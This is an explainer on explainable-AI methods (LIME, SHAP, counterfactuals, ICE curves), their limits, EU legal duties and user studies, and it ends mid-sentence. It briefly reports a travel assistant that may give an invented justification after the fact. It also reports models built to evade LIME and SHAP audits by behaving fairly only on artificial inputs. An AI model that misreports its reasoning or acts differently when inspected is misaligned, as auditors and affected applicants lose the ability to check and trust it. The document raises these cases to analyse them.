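# The next generation of real-time, visual and interactive tools for explaining AI decisions

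## What do model-agnostic explanations show, and what do they leave out?

Explainable AI is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Its best-known methods date from the 2010s and deal mainly with predictive models. A predictive model takes a set of facts about a case, called features, and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a loan applicant will repay. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule that leads from the features to the estimate, by adjusting the model until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes of past cases.

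Some of the resulting rules are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Other models combine hundreds of decision trees, or pass the input through many layers of a neural network, where a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. These models are opaque in the sense that no one can follow the calculation from input to output, even though anyone may inspect the numbers.

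Newer proposals for explaining such models add speed, interactive charts and conversation in plain language. Many of these tools still run the older methods underneath, so they are likely to leave out the same things.

### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes two approaches to making models interpretable. In interpretability by design, developers train only models that people can understand. In post-hoc interpretability, they train any model and apply an explanation method afterwards.

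The Explainable Boosting Machine is a prominent example of a model built to be readable. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a free software package from Microsoft, included its first implementation. The model learns one curve per feature and scores a case by adding up the heights of the curves at that case's feature values. *Analyzing Country-Level Vaccination Rates and Determinants of Practical Capacity* (2025), which applies the model to public-health data, describes the training. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to one feature, then uses the next feature to fit a tree to the remaining error, and cycles through all the features many times. Each tree makes only a tiny correction, so the order of the features hardly matters. The algorithm then adds up the trees for each feature to form that feature's curve.

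Because the prediction is the sum of these contributions, listing them explains a single case exactly, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out, and no second method is needed to estimate them. Nori and colleagues, who developed the model, claim it can be as accurate as many opaque ones. Additive models suit tables of named features better than photographs or free text, where one pixel or one word means little alone. An organisation may also have bought its model from a supplier and have no say in how it was built.

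Model-agnostic methods explain a model without looking inside it. They change the input, record the output, and summarise the results, so the same method still works if a neural network is replaced by another kind of model. Local explanations concern one decision, while global explanations describe the model's behaviour over many cases. The chapter *Methods Overview* in Molnar's book warns that the line between model-agnostic and model-specific methods can blur. For example, multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its weight and subtracting the average effect uses the model's internals, but gives the same result as a model-agnostic explanation.

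### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method is based on the premise that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

LIME first describes the case in terms of components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of an image. It then produces a large number of variants (5,000 in one of the runs that Ribeiro and colleagues report) by removing components at random, and runs the model on every variant. Variants that resemble the original count for more. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, with a cap on the number of components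 that the formula may use. In symbols, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the case $x$, with $\pi_x$ for the closeness weights, and the second penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are what the user sees. For a diagnosis of influenza they might count sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against.

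In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted forum posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test posts had the same coincidental pattern.

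Ribeiro and colleagues also name two weaknesses. First, the components used in an explanation may be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, no list of image patches can show that a model labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear formula will imitate it accurately. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's procedure introduces uncertainty because it learns its formula from a sample of neighbouring inputs.

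### Shapley values, with a loan application worked through

LIME leaves several settings to the user's judgement, including the width of the neighbourhood. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payout among players according to their contributions. In machine learning, the players are the features and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

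Imagine that the features of a case become known one at a time, in some order. Each time, the expected output moves. The Shapley value of a feature is the average movement that it causes, taken over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of already known features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ take this applicant's values and the others take values from a reference dataset. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before feature $i$.

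In an invented example of the arithmetic, a model gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the average score is 0.50. One applicant's expected score is 0.60 if only their income is known and 0.40 if only their recent loan is known. If both are known, it is 0.70, the applicant's actual score.

| Order in which the features become known | Change from income | Change from the recent loan |
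|---|---|---|
| Income first, then the loan | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| The loan first, then income | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.20 | 0.00 |

Income receives 0.20 and the recent loan 0.00, and their sum is exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The loan receives zero because it lowered the score in one situation and raised it by the same amount in the other. The attributions are correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignored the loan.

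One number per feature cannot show an interaction, such as the loan's effect depending on what else is known. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models* describes an extension, n-Shapley Values, that adds terms for pairs of features, triples and so on. In the loan case, this breakdown would give income +0.10, the loan −0.10 and the pair +0.20, which again adds up to 0.20. The added terms make the explanation longer, since ten features already form 45 pairs.

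Supporters of Shapley values rely on a uniqueness proof in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Among explanations that are sums of feature contributions, including LIME's, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent feature receives nothing, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting family of methods SHAP.

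Exact computation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic member of the family, estimates the values by regression on a sample of subsets. It is LIME with different settings. There is no complexity penalty, and a subset $S$ out of $M$ features has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

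Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the fitted formula to give the average output when no features are included and the actual output when all of them are.

In the loan example, the only open question is how to split the 0.20 between income and the loan. Least squares, applied to the scores 0.60 and 0.40, again gives all of it to income. The fitted formula's error is also visible, because it predicts 0.70 for income alone, while the model's average is 0.60.

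### Counterfactuals, ICE curves and partial dependence

Other methods skip the division of credit and report what the model does when an input changes. To see them at work, suppose that the lender's applicants fall into four groups of equal size, with these scores:

| | No recent loan | Recent loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| High income | 0.50 | 0.70 |

These scores reproduce all the averages in the example above. The applicant has a high income and a recent loan. Suppose the lender approves every applicant who scores 0.60 or more.

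A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and obtain a better result in future. A program finds one by searching for inputs close to the original that fall on the other side of the threshold. Here, without the recent loan, which has a Shapley value of zero, the applicant's score would drop to 0.50 and the lender would refuse.

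Counterfactuals are easy to state and faithful to the model, since each one is another of the model's predictions. But a single case often has several. Suppose an applicant with a low income and a recent loan scores 0.10, and would score 0.70 either without the loan or with a high income. The method doesn't determine which of these changes the lender should mention, though one is much easier to act on. Counterfactuals also don't show what would happen if the applicant actually made the change, because a real change in one feature usually brings changes in others.

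An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's output for one applicant changes as one feature varies over its whole range. A tutorial from the publisher Packt draws the curve by copying the applicant's record many times, giving each copy a different value of the feature, running the model on all the copies and plotting the outputs. Averaging the curves for all applicants gives the partial dependence plot, a global explanation of how the model's output varies with that feature.

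In the loan model, the ICE line for high earners rises from 0.50 without a recent loan to 0.70 with one, while the line for low earners falls from 0.70 to 0.10. The partial dependence plot averages the two, so it falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and describes neither group. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE plots to show the individual relationships that this averaging can hide.

Partial dependence and Shapley values are also closely related. The expected score with only the loan known, 0.40 in the Shapley calculation, is the height of the partial dependence plot at "recent loan". *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of teaching slides from SLDS at the University of Munich (LMU), uses the partial dependence function in this way to "remove" features without retraining the model. Both methods depend on averages over reference data, so they share a weakness.

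### The choice of reference data, and features that move together

A Shapley value always depends on the comparison group. The calculation above compared the applicant with all applicants. If we compare the same person with high earners only, using the same model, the starting average becomes 0.60. Income now contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison has a high income, and the recent loan contributes +0.10, so the ranking of the two features reverses.

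Molnar's chapter on *Shapley Values* reports the same effect with a real dataset. A model gave one male penguin a 0.21 probability of being female, against an average of 0.51. Bill length mattered most when the reference group was penguins of all species, but body weight mattered most when it was only the bird's own species. Neither answer is wrong, but an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't name its reference group. A lender that is allowed to choose the group can influence which reasons an applicant sees.

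Correlated features cause a different problem. To simulate a missing feature, these methods usually draw a value from another record, ignoring the values already fixed. This can produce a person who cannot exist, such as one whose monthly repayments exceed their monthly income. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020) lists strong correlation as one of the conditions under which partial dependence plots and LIME may fail.

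Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, which draw the missing features only from records that resemble the case. To make the computation manageable, they then assumed that features are independent. Returning to the conditional definition avoids the unrealistic cases that this assumption creates, but a feature the model never uses can then receive a large attribution because it correlates with one the model does use. For an audit of what a model uses, assuming independence is arguably better, since a feature with no effect on the output then gets an attribution of zero.

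*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, links correlation between features to global importance rankings that change under retraining. In one example, a credit model's inputs include annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which overlap heavily. When the model is retrained 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem states that if equally good models exist that rank the correlated features in opposite ways, no ranking can at once reflect each single model, stay the same under retraining and put all the features in order.

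The three authors have no institutional affiliation. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, which confirms the logic but not that the premise holds for any particular dataset. They also misdescribe an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that two properties cannot coexist, when SHAP has both. Their result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because SHAP computes the right values for each version of the model, and the values differ because the versions do. An applicant scored by one fixed model receives a stable description of that model, apart from sampling noise. But a lender that retrains its model every month may give different main reasons for the same refusal. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. That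 suits a general statement about the data or the lending policy, but it would not describe the model that made the decision.

### Disagreement between methods, and models built to deceive

Two explanation methods applied to the same decision often give different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. That figure shows that the problem is familiar, but not how often two methods disagree on a given model.

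Methods can disagree even when each is working correctly. Suppose a LIME-style formula is fitted to the same loan scores, with a neighbourhood so narrow that the case in which nothing is known has almost no weight. The formula then passes through the other three scores and gives income +0.30 and the recent loan +0.10, where KernelSHAP gave +0.20 and zero, although both methods used the same four scores. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes such methods as instances of one procedure, local function approximation, with different choices of how to perturb the input and how to measure the misfit. Users who see only the two bar charts can't pick the method that matches their question, because the charts don't show these choices.

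One response is to train the model so that explainers disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding agreement between explainers to the training objective, which lets a developer decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This spares users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods that miss the same things will also agree.

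*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a dishonest builder can hide a model's discrimination from both methods. LIME and KernelSHAP learn about a model from artificial inputs, which often look unlike real records. A builder can therefore make a model that discriminates against real applicants but not when the input looks artificial, and the explanation then describes the non-discriminatory behaviour. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language tasks, concludes that LIME and SHAP can be relied on only if the model was trained without malicious intent. *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt at a defence. This weakness matters more to an outside auditor than to a developer, who has no motive to deceive themselves.

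### The impossibility theorems and the replies to them

The most general criticism applies even when the model isn't designed to mislead explanation methods and the attributions are computed correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a person can infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Many users assume they can. They take a positive value to mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and zero to mean that the feature makes no difference.

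The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

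Bilodeau and colleagues then consider a user who sees the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the case, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. They judge a decision rule by how reliably it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true (specificity) and how reliably it rejects it when the second is true (sensitivity). Any rule that ignores the attribution has a specificity equal to one minus its sensitivity; a coin toss, for example, achieves 0.5 on both. They prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two.

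The proof uses the fact that these methods average over distant reference data. However the model behaves close to the applicant, changing its behaviour far away, where other reference cases lie, can bring the attribution to any chosen value. A model whose output rises with income near the applicant can therefore have the same explanation as one whose output falls.

The result requires, first, that features can vary continuously around the case and that some reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question but within the feature's range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions bent in this way. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the direction of the effect. The result is also a worst-case one, so a rule counts as a failure if it fails for any model in the class, including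 models that no training process would produce. A defender of SHAP could reasonably reply that trained models are better behaved.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the objection that the theorem concerns only contrived functions. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and sampled 20 test cases from each dataset. For every case, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the model's true response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on nearly all the tasks. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably, and every method was near chance on images. The networks were small, and the tasks were the team's own formalisation of what users want to know, but the results show that the problem also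 occurs in models trained on real data.

Several replies accept the theorem but dispute its implications. The mildest comes from Molnar, who cites the result in *Shapley Values* and advises reading a Shapley value as a contribution relative to the reference data, with no information about the effect of small changes to a feature. He recommends showing it beside an ICE curve, which does show that effect. This works well for the loan applicant, because the attribution accounts for the difference between 0.50 and 0.70, and the ICE curve shows how the recent loan affects the prediction at this income.

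Others blame the axioms. Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match what people use them for. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) calls the relevance of the usual axioms to feature attribution debatable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) drops completeness and builds a replacement from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. It chooses a sensible attribution for these models and combines such pieces to get the attribution for any continuous model. With one natural choice for the boxes, the result is the partial dependence function with all values of the other features weighted equally. The theorem does not apply to methods that lack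 completeness, but that alone does not make them informative about how a model's output changes, because a single point on a partial dependence curve gives the curve's height and not its slope.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues against scoring features one at a time. It proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed in those cases. It therefore proposes a network that explains its own predictions in terms of groups, so the method is not model-agnostic.

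Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user needs to know, then querying the model about exactly that. For example, a user who wants to know whether a feature matters near a particular case can vary that feature many times and check whether the output changes. They prove that this works with enough queries, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of the models that do react. Those evaluations would take about 20 seconds at a thousandth of a second each, but more than five hours at one second each.

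## Who needs explanations, how soon, and what do researchers propose to build?

Bilodeau and colleagues advise first settling what the user needs to know, then querying the model about exactly that. Following this advice leads to a different explanation for each person involved in a decision. The developer of a loan model wants to know where it makes mistakes. A loan officer must decide whether to follow its score for one applicant. The applicant wants to know why they were refused and whether anything would change the decision, and an auditor wants to know whether the lender treats some groups of applicants worse than others. Their deadlines also range from less than a second to several weeks.

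### What each kind of user asks

Developers ask the most technical questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists 112 questions about machine-learning models and marks which users each one concerns. Those for data scientists include which training examples most influenced a prediction, whether errors cluster in particular groups of cases, and whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated (about 70% of applicants with a score of 0.70 should repay). Developers can work with charts that mean little to other people, and they usually have time to try a second method when the first gives an odd result.

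Professionals who decide with a model's help know their own field but often little about machine learning. According to Paterakis and colleagues, engineers who hand a model over to them tend to supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have explained the model. But the doctors or road-safety managers who receive the list want to know what would happen after an intervention they could make, and whether the data hold under all conditions. LIME and SHAP can't answer that, because they describe the model and not the causes at work in the world. In a study that Paterakis and colleagues cite, 14 experts who examined explanations of medical diagnoses asked for help in thinking of alternative hypotheses and for access to the raw data.

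Paterakis and colleagues sort users by expertise into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, but an applicant whom a lender has turned down is usually none of these. The question bank includes the applicant's main question, what small and plausible change would lead to a different prediction, but they assign it to domain experts and analysts.

Other researchers pay more attention to laypeople. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed designs for presenting explanations. The intended users were domain experts in 48 cases, non-experts in 38, AI experts in 22 and no particular group in 21. Researchers may still know less about the people affected by AI decisions than the 38 cases suggest. They often recruited participants through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and someone paid to judge an imaginary loan loses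 nothing by misreading the explanation.

That count has no separate category for auditors. Kabir, Hossain and Andersson (2025), in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a financial regulator who checks a credit-scoring model for bias and compliance with the law. An explanation of one applicant's score is of little use for this, because discrimination shows up in comparisons between groups. A dishonest builder can also make a model that causes LIME and KernelSHAP to give misleading explanations, so an auditor needs access to the model or its past decisions as well as the explanations the lender chooses to provide.

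### How soon is soon enough?

Paterakis and colleagues call real-time explanation an open problem because many methods need too much computation to explain a decision without delaying it. They don't say how long a delay is acceptable, and no single limit would suit every use. A more workable definition of "real time" is soon enough for the reader to act on the explanation.

Payments have the tightest time limit. Paterakis and colleagues use fraud detection as an example and argue that a bare "yes" or "no" is inadequate, because people need to know which factors led to the warning and how confident the model is. How soon they need the explanation depends on who makes the decision. If an analyst must approve each block, the analyst has to receive and read the explanation while the customer waits. If the bank's software blocks the payment by itself, the explanation can wait until the customer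 complains or an employee reviews the case.

During a medical consultation, a doctor can wait a few seconds for computation but has little time to read, so reading time matters as much as computing time. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) presents a patient's risk of returning to hospital first as a SHAP-style bar chart and then as a short exchange of questions and answers. Paterakis and colleagues cite an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In another experiment, with 70 participants, those who received more of the relevant information spent longer on the task and did not perform significantly better.

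People in a moving vehicle have even less attention to spare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists a study of intelligent vehicles in which explanations appeared as pop-up messages. It also finds that researchers seldom measure whether an explanation attracts attention when it should, or whether it interrupts what the person is doing. Both matter a great deal to a driver. A driver can use a brief reason for sudden braking, while the full analysis is for the engineers who examine the event later.

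People appealing a refusal have the most time, days or weeks, so even a method that needs five hours of computation would be fast enough. The explanation mainly needs to be correct and complete enough to argue with. The law on explanations deals mostly with appeals.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed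 description of every step satisfies this duty. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation provides something close to this. A chart of Shapley values fits the suggestion less well. In the loan example of the previous section, the recent loan had a value of zero, although the lender would have refused the applicant without that loan.

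Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a second right: people can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that people make based on a model's output, whereas the GDPR provision concerns automated ones. Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

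It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Legal 500 reports that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027. Even after that date, a private lender's existing model may stay outside the Act because, according to Legal 500, high-risk systems already in use by then come under it only if their design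 changes significantly.

Neither right requires an immediate explanation. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to answer a request, with up to two more months for complicated cases, and Article 86 sets no deadline. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring real-time explanations. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. An explanation that arrives after the decision can't help them do this, though the article prescribes neither an explanation method nor a response time. The Omnibus postponed this requirement, among other duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for providers and users of Annex III systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

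### What the surveys propose, and on what evidence

The law leaves the form of an explanation largely open, and researchers have made many suggestions. Besides the works already named, these include *XAI 2.0*, a 2024 manifesto on explainable AI (XAI) by a group of specialists led by Luca Longo. Researchers arrived at their proposals in quite different ways. Some conducted systematic reviews, searching databases with fixed terms and selecting papers by fixed criteria.

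| Work | Method | Material | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cappuccio and colleagues | Systematic review, June to December 2024 | 146 papers out of 7,084 search results | HERMES, a website that helps designers choose an explanation interface |
| Zhang and colleagues | Systematic review, searches in September 2023 and January 2024 | 100 articles with 121 user studies | Define where, why, for whom, what and how to explain before designing or testing |
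| Kabir and colleagues | Systematic review of work from 2022 to 2025 | 3,173 search results before screening | Human-centred design, interactive explanation, standard evaluation |
| Paterakis and colleagues | Non-systematic review and framework | Comparison with 13 earlier surveys | Holistic Explainable AI (HXAI), which explains every stage of building a model |
| Longo and colleagues | Position paper by specialists | No systematic search | A list of 27 open problems in nine groups |
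| Mathur and Desai | Argument | Three illustrative scenarios | Study the whole conversation in which an explanation occurs |

Nearly all of these researchers want explanations to be interactive. Cappuccio and colleagues report that users found it helpful to filter and compare views, and that what-if exploration improved comprehension in studies they reviewed. They counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones, while Zhang and colleagues found 44 interactive designs and 42 static ones. Neither split describes the field as a whole, because both teams searched for work on interaction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so many studies still rely on screenshots or prepared text because a working interactive system takes more resources to build and is harder to control in an experiment.

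Mathur and Desai go further, arguing that the timing, tone and history of a conversation are part of the explanation and determine whether it works. In one scenario, adapted from studies of older adults, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, that it has noticed something she should discuss with her doctor. When she asks what it noticed, the app lists her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. Confused, she puts the phone down and never raises the matter with her doctor. Mathur and Desai blame the app's failure to adapt to her over several turns, but they concede that the technical wording may also have confused her. One plain sentence might have worked just as well as a dialogue, so the scenario illustrates a failure but doesn't show that dialogue would fix it.

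Another of their scenarios shows a danger in their own proposal, which is that a good conversation can make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. A travel assistant justifies a recommendation by citing a user's earlier remarks about his child and his love of the outdoors. The answer satisfies him, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant made up a plausible reason afterwards.

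The proposals also all call for explanations that adapt to the user, but they differ in how the adaptation is done. HERMES leaves it to the designer, who selects up to six criteria, such as the field of application, the type of user and the AI model. The site then returns cards with guidelines and links to the papers behind them. Cappuccio and colleagues imagine a company that wants to explain to clinicians why a neural network has detected cervical cancer in an MRI scan. HERMES suggests methods such as counterfactuals and decision rules, and recommends interviewing clinicians and observing their work.

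Those suggestions are based on user studies, because Cappuccio and colleagues excluded papers without one. But 33 of the papers measured trust and only 14 measured how well people performed a task, so a method that succeeded in a study may only have made people more trusting. Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that many of the guidelines are still generic and that they have not yet evaluated the platform with users.

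HXAI adapts while the system is running. The framework has six parts. Five explain the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output and its quality. The sixth is an agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It would gather results from the other five, request further analyses when necessary, and phrase the answer for the person asking. For instance, if a model performs badly on rare cases, the agent could connect the imbalance in the data with an unsuitable measure of success in the set-up. No explanation of a single prediction would reveal that connection.

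Paterakis and colleagues have not built HXAI or tested it on users, and a study they cite raises a doubt about their aim of explaining every stage to everyone. In that study, 36 people with varied expertise used software that builds models automatically. The domain experts preferred a simple, readable model that imitated the complex one as a whole, and only the machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of the learning process. This supports adapting explanations to the user, but it also suggests that many users are better off with no information about some stages. Adaptation also makes it harder for auditors to check that a lender gives everyone the same account of the same rule, if the system words its reasons differently for each applicant.

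The third point of agreement is the need for common standards of evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues document it best. Only 34 of the 121 studies in their review reported what participants knew about AI, and 61 did not report participants' ages. Without such details, nobody can tell which users an explanation suits, which also undermines the case for adaptation. Zhang and colleagues ask for standard reporting and for validated instruments such as the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire that asks users to rate the quality of an explanation.

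Paterakis and colleagues propose their question bank as a benchmark and have used it to check which questions existing tools can answer. They found low coverage even when they took the best tool in each category for every component. Most open-source explanation tools focus on the model's output and explain little about the data or the learning process. However, the comparison also includes the researchers' own unbuilt framework, HXAI, and favours it because they wrote the questions. Three of the five researchers also work for JADBio, a company that sells software for building models automatically. Even a tool that can answer a question may do so in a way its user does not understand.

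Mathur and Desai doubt that a standard test of isolated explanations can capture what happens in a conversation, because the same sentence comes across differently after a frustrating exchange than it does on its own. They want researchers to study explanations inside real conversations and to consider qualities such as empathy and responsiveness alongside trust. This would bring the tests closer to actual use, but the results would be harder to compare because no two participants would receive quite the same explanation.

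## How can one tell whether a person has understood a model?

Researchers need to agree on what an explanation should achieve before they can set a common standard for testing explanations. Most would say "understanding", but they use the word for at least four different things. A loan officer may feel they understand the scoring model, be able to predict its score for a new applicant, be able to find the cases it gets wrong, or make better lending decisions with its help. None of these guarantees the others. An officer can correctly predict that the model will refuse everyone from a certain district without realising that this is a fault. Another can improve their results by always following the score without understanding anything about it.

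### The feeling of understanding

The feeling of having understood a model is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. But people tend to overestimate how well they understand a device or process, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". For example, cyclists may feel sure they know how their gears work until asked to draw them.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. Their participants had no technical background and worked with a spreadsheet-like screen that explained individual predictions with SHAP. From these local explanations, they formed an idea of how the model behaved in general. Forty people worked with a moderator and 107 crowd workers worked alone. Participants were less convinced that they understood the model once the researchers had examined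 their understanding.

Generalizing from single cases is especially risky with SHAP. In the loan model from the first section, a recent loan has a Shapley value of zero for an applicant with a high income but −0.20 for one with a low income. Someone who saw only the first applicant's chart might feel certain that recent loans don't matter.

Questionnaires are also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' reported reliance on an AI system with their behaviour. Those who reported more reliance followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence to decide tended to report less reliance, so high reliance ratings may partly come from people who check less. *Can AI Explanations Make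 You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which ratings did not predict how well people made decisions.

### Predicting the output and finding errors

To test whether participants can predict a model's output, researchers show them several cases with explanations, then ask what the model will output for a new case. They can check each answer by running the model. In a variant, they alter one feature and ask how the output will change. This would catch anyone who took the recent loan's Shapley value of zero to mean that the model ignores the loan.

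Predicting a model's output is only a substitute for what most users need, since a lender who wants to know the output can run the model. According to Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca's team found that results on substitute tasks could not be used to predict results on real decision tasks. A person who predicts a model perfectly may also share all its mistakes.

To test whether people can find a model's errors, researchers need a fault they already know about, so they usually plant one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe how to score two such tasks. In debugging, a developer uses explanations to repair a model, and the score is the repaired model's accuracy on new data. In auditing, a researcher must name the bias in the training data, and the answer is scored as right or wrong. The test should also include models without faults, because a participant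 who suspects every model will be right about every planted fault. Even then, people who know they are looking for a fault search harder than a loan officer does in ordinary work.

### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions takes a controlled experiment. One group receives the AI's advice alone, another receives the advice with an explanation, and the researchers compare how often each group decides correctly. Without the advice-only group, they might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the advice.

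Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people followed the right advice or just followed more of it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate these possibilities. Participants answer once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the user was right and the AI was wrong. In words, the formulas that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces are:

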